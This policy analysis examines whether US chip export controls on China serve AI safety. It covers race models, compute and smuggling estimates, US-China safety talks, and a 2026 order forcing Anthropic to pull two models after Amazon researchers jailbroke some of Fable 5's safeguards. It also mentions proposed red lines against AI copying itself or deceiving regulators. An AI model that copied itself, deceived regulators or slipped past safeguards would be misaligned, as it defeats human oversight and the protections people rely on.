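| Case | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Controls widen the gap | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Controls widen the gap and raise enmity | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls barely widen the gap and raise enmity | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 55% |
| No controls, but more trust | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

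In this model, controls reduce the risk only if they widen the gap by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. If enmity rises by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, the gap has to grow by more than a quarter, from 0.4 to over 0.5. Supporters expect controls to widen the gap a lot, while critics expect them to raise enmity a lot, and both could be reasoning correctly from different estimates. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure enmity between the United States and China on this scale.

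The gap in the formula is also between the top two teams, whoever they are. Controls on China therefore help only if the American companies act as one team, as with the argument about time.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the average chance of disaster is 50%. If they know each other's, it is 67%, because a team that knows it has a close rival will cut corners. This complicates the case for having governments count each other's chips, since each would learn how close the other was. But supporters want to count chips in order to enforce limits, and the teams in the basic model cannot agree on limits. The paper suggests that friendlier teams could use agreements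 to escape the race.

The model also assumes that safety work only slows a developer down, although a developer that understands its models better might also build better ones. It assumes that every team has the same level of enmity, and that the race has a single finish line. Real companies release one model after another and could learn from a small accident before they had a big one. The model is most useful for showing that people who argue for a longer lead also need to consider how the policy affects enmity.

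### Trust and the terms of an agreement

Some safety advocates want the United States and China to agree to stop or limit the most dangerous AI development, and think chip controls damage the trust such an agreement would need. Each government would have to believe that the other was not secretly breaking the agreement. After years of US efforts to hold back its AI, China might suspect that a proposed pause was another attempt to do so.

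The same critics also argue that China is unlikely to sign an agreement that leaves it permanently behind, so both countries would probably need the same limit. The United States would then have to stop and let China catch up, or reduce its own capabilities. The more successful the controls, the larger the lead Washington would have to give up, and the harder the agreement would be for an American president to accept. This contradicts the argument that a lead gives the United States something to bargain with.

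The Cold War offers some support, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles only after the Soviets had largely caught up. But in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads, the two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests, which left each side's existing weapons alone. A narrow agreement on AI, such as a ban on particular dangerous uses, might likewise be possible while one country is ahead.

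Some people who don't fear an AI catastrophe also doubt the value of chip controls as a bargaining tool. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, warns in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that controls on chips and other hardware won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. If China can manage without American chips, it has less reason to make concessions to get them.

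Supporters of the controls reasonably answer that the two governments may never reach an agreement, in which case a safety advocate might well prefer that China had fewer chips. Whether to support the controls therefore depends largely on how likely an agreement would be without them. An advocate who put the chance at 5% would lose little by supporting them, while one who put it at 50% might be giving up the best hope of avoiding a catastrophe. Ending the controls also wouldn't restore trust by itself, because Washington and Beijing would still disagree about Taiwan, trade and much else.

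Some effective altruists also worry that chip controls could make a war over something other than AI more likely. Governments have usually reserved severe trade restrictions for countries they treat as outcasts, such as Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The threat of becoming an outcast gives other countries a reason not to attack their neighbours. If the United States restricts important civilian technology before China has attacked anyone, China has less to lose by attacking. This argument is logical, but the effect is probably small, since China still sells a huge amount abroad and would risk most of that trade in a war.

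### Should anyone call export controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argued in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that Americans who confuse the two harm the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. A reply from Silicon Ranch recounts her stories of American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls or assumed they would support it. Qian asked why anyone would naturally expect a person from China to help with such research. She quoted a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

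Qian worries that if "AI safety" comes to mean keeping chips from China, Chinese researchers who care about dangerous AI will look as if they are working for the other side. More broadly, she opposes making scientists choose between the United States and China, arguing in *Bridge or Border* that this will leave the world less able to deal with threats both countries face.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, and it is about the plan's language rather than chip controls, so it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about race language more directly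 than it supports Qian's about export controls.

Silicon Ranch accepts many of Qian's complaints and all of her advice on talking to Chinese researchers, but still maintains that the controls are a safety policy. If they limit how many people can build dangerous AI, they reduce the risk whether or not Chinese researchers like them. The reply then makes three further points:

- Different institutions can do different jobs. The US government and RAND can work on controls while METR, which tests AI models for dangers, and Concordia AI build relationships with Chinese developers.
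- Chinese developers and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and don't need Americans to persuade them.
- Controls combined with cooperation are better than controls alone, and controls alone are better than cooperation alone.

The point about Chinese self-interest is strong, because nobody in Beijing would survive a global catastrophe either. The division of labour is less convincing, because several American safety organisations share funders with RAND and a suspicious Chinese official might not see much separation between them.

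Silicon Ranch supports its ranking of the options by comparing chips to nuclear weapons. It argues that stopping other countries from getting the bomb matters more than helping them with nuclear safety, though doing both would be best. An important weakness of the comparison is that most countries that gave up nuclear weapons did so under a treaty that promised them help with peaceful nuclear power, while the United States imposed chip controls on China without offering anything similar. Chips also have far more ordinary uses than warheads.

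Silicon Ranch would also widen "AI safety" to include harms that people cause with AI, such as repression and mass surveillance. That makes it easier to call the controls a safety policy, but it strengthens Qian's objection, because a researcher in Beijing can publicly oppose human extinction much more easily than they can oppose the Chinese government's surveillance.

Very little in this exchange requires Qian to oppose the controls or Silicon Ranch to reject her advice. An American researcher could support the controls as national security policy, as most safety organisations have done when writing to officials, and use the word "safety" only for work that Chinese colleagues can join.

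### Chips that no outsider can count

Some safety advocates want to check a later agreement by counting chips, but outsiders would find Chinese chips harder to count than Nvidia's. If controls meant to slow Chinese AI push Chinese developers towards Huawei and other Chinese companies, they could make such an agreement harder to check.

Ding's argument that China has time to build its own chip industry makes this more worrying. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) adds to the concern by arguing that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The paper is mainly about American strategy and national stability, but if it is right, inspectors will eventually have to deal with AI that runs on Chinese chips.

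The problem is less serious if the United States restricts chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, so that China still depends on imports. Helen Toner of CSET thinks the original plan to control the machines was sound, and that policymakers were wrong to shift their attention to chips.

Supporters of chip controls can point out that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and was already paying for one. Selling China more Nvidia chips might slow that effort but would not end it. Beijing also probably would not accept American chips that foreigners could track, given its suspicions about the H20. Inspectors could count chips in China reliably only if the Chinese government let them, and then they could visit Huawei's factories too.

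### Who should be first?

Many arguments for the controls assume that powerful AI would be safer if Americans built it first. Some effective altruists reject this assumption. They consider the American political system better than China's, but they don't think it would help engineers control a machine much more intelligent than themselves.

Amadori and colleagues explain why people who agree that AI will soon be extremely powerful still disagree about who should have it. Under what they call the "dominance doctrine", the first country to build superintelligent AI will be able to control it and use it to overpower its rivals. Under the "extinction doctrine", nobody will be able to control it, so humanity loses no matter who builds it first. Co-author Andrea Miotti founded the campaign group ControlAI.

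Those who trust neither country can also point out that China regulates AI. According to Lawfare, a company there must document where its training data came from, pass tests covering 31 kinds of risk and submit an emergency plan before it can register a generative AI service. But these tests cover content safety, meaning what the model writes, so passing them is little evidence that a developer could control a much more capable system. The US government also found that a DeepSeek model was much easier to misuse than American ones.

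The usual reply is that the more AI matters, the more it matters who gets it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts this reasoning and prefers "the free world" to be first, but argues that safety rules would make very little difference to who wins. In the race model, the reply is weaker when the AI is less likely to stay under control. A team that wins instead of an equally safe rival gains s × e, where s is the chance that the AI stays under control and e is the enmity between the teams. With enmity at 0.8, winning is worth 0.72 if that chance is 90%, but only 0.08 if it is 10%, because the AI will probably cause a disaster whichever country builds it.

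People who expect engineers to solve the control problem have good reason to care whether the US or China is ahead, but those who expect engineers to fail should care much more about stopping or slowing AI development in both countries. They may still support chip controls, as MIRI did with the AI Diffusion Rule, if the controls delay dangerous AI without making an agreement to stop it less likely.

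## Have chip controls slowed Chinese AI or prevented cooperation on safety?

Safety advocates who want a longer American lead are relying on chip controls to slow Chinese AI. Those who want an agreement with Beijing fear that the controls make one less likely. The evidence on both points is incomplete. The controls have very probably left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have. It is much less clear how much this has delayed their models, which are roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. The two governments signed statements and held talks on AI while the United States was tightening the controls, so the controls have not prevented all cooperation, though they may have limited it.

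### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with delays ranging from four to 14 months.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The likely ranges are 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the average over many models is more reliable than a comparison of any two.

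In May 2026 Epoch AI published a shorter gap of four months, but this is the gap between open-weight and closed models from any country. It is a rough guide to China because the best open-weight models on the list are Chinese, though Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, did about as well as an Anthropic model from February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take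 a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as an Anthropic model from November 2025.

AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also cautions that the results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October for a newer Zhipu model. That result comes from a different set of hacking tests, so it doesn't show that the gap grew over the summer.

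Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The index used Arena scores, which come from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one (Fortune, 2026).

A percentage is a poor way to express that lead because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point. The difference in points determines how often voters should prefer one model's answers to another's. If the leading model scores about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and voters should prefer its answers about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but everyday questions are a poor test of hacking or advanced research, so the Stanford result is compatible with a delay of several months on harder tasks.

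### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers usually measure a country's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many operations per second. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had produced, then divided the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately at roughly 3% of the world total, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

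Later, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes rented chips and estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. A companion ChinaTalk article based its estimate on how much compute Chinese companies seemed to need and reached almost the same number. The two analysts didn't share their results until they had finished, but the companion article notes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

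| What the estimate includes | China's share of AI compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | A little over 8% | Sum of two Epoch AI estimates |
| Chips traced to China since 2022 through customs and production data | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| All chips that China has access to, including rented ones | About 14% | ChinaTalk |

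Much of the difference between these numbers therefore comes from what is counted. In all of them, China is far behind the United States. Epoch AI also reports that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time, as supporters of the controls would expect. But it would also have fallen without the controls if American companies had spent more on data centres.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

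Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal supply chains. Epoch AI lowers that number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about 25% of smuggled chips, so each known chip counts as four. Each would count as ten if they detected 10%, or as 1.25 if they detected 80%. The 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and affects the result more than any other assumption.

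The second method is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists have found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each. The median estimate is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund later used that median. Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the CNAS work, and ChinaTalk also built on it to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

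According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including direct purchases by universities.

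Smuggling on this scale supports the doubters, because it means the controls fail to stop many chips from reaching China. It also gives supporters reason to think better enforcement would have a large effect, since it could cut off up to a third of China's supply.

### How much can Huawei make?

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

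Epoch AI built up its estimate from the supply of memory, which limits Huawei's production more than anything else at present:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory that is easier to get in China
- 430,000 chips with high-bandwidth memory from old Samsung stocks or from smugglers
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 chips with other smuggled high-bandwidth memory

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report on what Huawei expects to ship. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will use up the old stocks this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

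This is some of the best evidence that the controls work, because it shows how they limit production. BIS has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. Huawei's main manufacturer also lacks the best chipmaking machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer can. The Institute for Progress also attributes Huawei's low output to the controls on machines. Without the controls, China might still have struggled to make such chips, but it could have bought the memory and machines it lacks.

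Forecasts of Huawei's output have been poor, however. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks it made 800,000, many of them with foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, had used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, double the highest public estimates. Its main conclusion has held up better, because it expected Huawei to reach only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026 even at that level.

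Huawei is also gaining customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia had warned that roughly this would happen. The extra revenue hasn't yet removed the limits on memory and machines.

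### What do Chinese developers say about shortages?

Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have publicly said they are short of compute, according to the Hudson Institute, which supports strict controls. Their statements are consistent with estimates of China's supply. But stressing a shortage also benefits these executives, because it makes their models look more impressive, explains why they are behind, and may persuade Beijing to give them more help.

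Chinese developers' claims about replacing Nvidia need similar care. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that Huawei chips were used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not say which one used its chips. Pre-training needs by far the most compute, so if Huawei's chips were used only for later stages, V4 is weak evidence that Chinese developers can manage without Nvidia.

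### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody can observe how far Chinese models would have trailed US models without the controls, so the controls' effect on the gap can't be measured directly. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months. The controls account for six of those months if Chinese models would otherwise have been one month behind, but they have not widened the gap so far if Chinese models would have been seven months behind anyway. Epoch AI's comparison also starts in 2023, after the first broad chip rule, so it has no earlier baseline.

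Export controls can be working even if Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones, because Chinese developers can copy American models' outputs and methods whatever chips they have. They also had good chips for much of the period. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which, like the A800, Nvidia could sell to China until the 2023 rule. R1's success therefore reflects a loophole in the first rule and did not test the stricter rules that followed.

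Training one good model also takes a small share of China's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. A site with 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their top speed could do that in about 17 days. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and came within two points of it on Epoch AI's index. It used about an eleventh of the training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

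This supports the doubters, because controls that leave China with millions of H100-equivalents can't stop it from training models like Kimi K2.5. Chatham House makes a similar argument about DeepSeek, attributing its low costs to better use of memory and computer-generated training data. But the final training run is only part of the work, and a test score doesn't directly show the choice IAPS described between research and serving customers.

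A shortage of chips in China doesn't prove that the controls work. American companies can't get as many chips as they want either, and Chinese companies have less money to spend. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Beijing added to the shortage by restricting imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. Even a shortage caused entirely by the controls would matter to the AI race only if it delayed Chinese models.

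Prices are better evidence of the controls' effect than complaints are. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a fixed budget buys half to two-thirds as many chips. The controls probably cause much of the markup, although some could reflect worldwide scarcity.

Jin and colleagues come closest to a proper comparison, but they studied developers' behaviour, not the quality of models. They counted how often programmers copied open-source language-model projects to work on ("forking") around major US policy announcements. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards ways of running AI with less compute.

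The American projects serve as a rough comparison group, so a worldwide surge of interest in AI can't easily explain the whole difference, though something else that mainly affected China at the same time could. Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association, and it doesn't show how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. If the controls caused the shift, they may have encouraged the spread of open-weight models, which many safety advocates consider harder to control.

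The controls' effect on computing power is easier to estimate than their effect on models. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If each were as fast as an H200, together they would provide as much computing power as Huawei's entire estimated output for the year. Shipping or withholding them would therefore make a large difference to China's supply. How many months that would add to or take off the gap depends on how much Chinese developers can achieve through efficiency and copying.

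*US Chip Export Controls and China's AI* (Miller, 2025) proposed judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. Current evidence on chipmaking supports those who favour the controls, while the evidence on models supports those who doubt them. Market share is harder to judge, because Huawei is winning orders at home but makes too few chips to compete widely abroad.

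Chinese companies' internal records would come closest to showing whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI. If researchers knew how many chips each developer had each month and which projects it had delayed or cancelled, they could compare companies that lost access to chips with companies that kept it, for example by renting abroad. Without those records, outsiders could compare companies that receive a large batch of H200s with Chinese competitors that do not. If the companies with more chips soon pulled ahead, that would be good evidence that the controls had been holding them back.

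### What have the two governments agreed on?

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023. The signatories acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations.

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation used the meeting partly to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Biden and Xi stated that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts both events as progress. The nuclear statement was a modest step, since it included no means of verification and didn't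 require either side to give up anything it was known to want.

China did not join the governments' statement at the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' safety pledges there. In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List. Another Chinese company deciding whether to sign a safety pledge would have noticed that signing had not protected Zhipu. This is one of the clearer ways export controls could discourage cooperation, though it doesn't show that any company refused to sign.

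Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for where the two countries might agree by comparing 44 government and company documents from both, collected in April 2024. They coded each passage by the risk or policy it discussed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know how AI systems work.

That is encouraging for people who want talks, but it is limited evidence that talks would succeed. Governments can use the same words about transparency and still refuse to let each other inspect a data centre. Much of the American material also came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since cancelled. Two co-authors, Jeffrey Ding and Kristy Loke, have publicly criticised how Americans describe competition with China, so they may have been more ready than a hawk to see common ground.

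### Did new controls stop the talks?

If new controls stopped cooperation, progress should have come mainly after the United States loosened them. The dates don't fit that pattern well.

| Date | Chip controls | Cooperation on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad rule | |
| October 2023 | Tightened | |
| November 2023 | | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | | Geneva talks |
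| November 2024 | | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Tightened | |
| April 2025 | H20 restricted | |
| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | |
| January 2026 | H200 rule loosened | |
| September 2026 | | AI dialogue announced |
| November 2026 | Remote access restricted | |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023. The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement followed within 13 months, and the United States did not loosen the controls in the meantime. This is fairly strong evidence that controls don't make cooperation impossible, though the governments might have agreed on more without them.

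The later dates fit the critics' view better. Nearly two years passed between the nuclear statement and the announcement of a new AI dialogue in September 2026, which came after Trump had allowed H200 sales. But Trump had also replaced Biden in January 2025, and his administration avoided the word "safety". Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A US government with little interest in safety could have slowed the talks even without chip controls.

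AI had also changed by September 2026, and that summer's attack on Hugging Face gave both governments more reason to worry about accidents. Trump met Xi in September, and leaders often want something to announce at a summit. There are too few events and too many possible causes to tell from the timing whether selling H200s helped.

Taiwan is another possible cause of delays. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China is evidently willing to stop security talks over an unrelated dispute. It could stop AI talks over chip controls, but also for reasons unrelated to chips.

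Chinese officials' complaints about the controls are weak evidence that the controls make Beijing less willing to cooperate on safety, because officials would complain either way about a policy that hurts Chinese companies. Beijing's treatment of the H20 also suggests that it values access to American chips less than its complaints imply. If so, lifting the controls would earn the United States less goodwill than some safety advocates hope.

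### Have scientists kept talking?

Unofficial meetings on AI safety have continued through several rounds of controls. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Participants first called for coordinated action on AI risks in a statement from Ditchley, England. They then met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, such as copying themselves without permission or deceiving regulators. Further meetings followed in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025.

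These meetings show that some prominent Chinese scientists will discuss catastrophic risks with foreigners despite the controls. They are less informative about scientists who stayed away, or about whether Chinese officials took the advice. A survey asking Chinese researchers why they declined invitations would better test the claim that export controls have damaged trust.

It may soon become clearer whether chip controls prevent the governments from cooperating on safety. BIS restricted remote access to chips two months after the new dialogue was announced, and Congress may enact further controls by the end of 2026. If Beijing cancels or postpones meetings and cites the controls as its reason, the critics will have much better evidence than they do now. If the talks continue and produce agreements, it will be harder to argue that the controls and cooperation are incompatible.

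## Who has tried to restrict the release of AI models, and for what reasons?

Chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models, but they don't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight American model or training a new model on a closed model's answers. Since 2024, members of Congress and officials in two administrations have tried to control models directly. The Commerce Department went furthest in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models the company had just released.

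Most of the people behind these measures gave China as their main reason, though several also cited dangers that worry safety advocates, such as biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. No safety organisation that commented on the June order endorsed it without reservation, but some safety advocates want the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

### Proposals and rules before the Anthropic order

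"Catastrophe" in this table includes deliberate misuse as well as loss of control.

| Measure | Date | What it covered | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | May 2024 | Exports of AI systems, and Americans' work on them with foreigners | Both | A House committee approved it, but it did not become law |
| Commerce Department report | July 2024 | Open-weight models | Both | Recommended monitoring instead of limits |
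| AI Diffusion Rule, weights provision | January 2025 | Weights of the most powerful closed models | Both | Never enforced, later repealed |
| Hawley's bill | January 2025 | AI trade, research and investment with China | China | Did not become law |
| White House memo and House bill on distillation | April 2026 | Chinese copying of American models | China | A House committee approved the bill |

The ENFORCE Act came from the leading China hawks in the House. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it with John Moolenaar and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild. Export law largely exempts published information, so the Commerce Department's authority over open-weight models was doubtful. The bill would have given the department explicit power to license exports of AI systems. McCaul wanted to keep American AI from strengthening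 China's military and surveillance. But the bill's interim definition of covered systems followed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which listed the risks as help with biological weapons, automated hacking and the evasion of human control. Supporters of open models feared that officials could use the bill to require a licence to post weights online.

Two months later, the Commerce Department published a report on open-weight models that Biden had requested in the same executive order. Its staff judged these models by "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule them out, and they advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Meta and Mozilla had urged the department not to restrict open weights.

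The weights provision of the AI Diffusion Rule reflected the same reasoning. It applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For comparison, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

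6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

or a little over a third of the limit. BIS wanted the limit to stay above the best open-weight model, because a control on anything weaker would protect weights that were no better than ones people could download. It cited weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had asked for controls on some weights, and MIRI gave the whole rule general support. Most of the opposition was to the rule's limits on chips.

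Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. He cited China as his reason. The bill would have banned American companies from doing AI research with Chinese organisations or investing in Chinese AI, and banned imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries. Critics warned that under the import ban, Americans could face prison for downloading DeepSeek's models. That September, however, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made developers, wherever they were based, take part in a government testing programme before releasing their most advanced models. The programme would have tested for risks including loss of control.

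### Measures against distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and uses the answers to train another model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic said that copying helped China get around the chip controls, and that the copies might lack the safeguards that stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon.

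In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on an industrial scale and promised to share information about the copying with American companies. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, to identify and punish foreign organisations that copy closed American models. Both China hawks and the companies whose models were being copied supported these measures.

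The main practical objection is that distillation is also an ordinary way to make small, cheap models, and that a customer who copies a model can look much like a heavy user. Companies may therefore need to know much more about their customers. In June it turned out that Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who use it to find and repair flaws in software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

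Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, sources told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received Lutnick's letter. He relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out:

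- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. Other companies had also built Fable 5 into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's foreign employee could reach the model through such a product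 without logging in to Anthropic.

When Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5 on 26 June, he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for testing. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to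 reimpose the order if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

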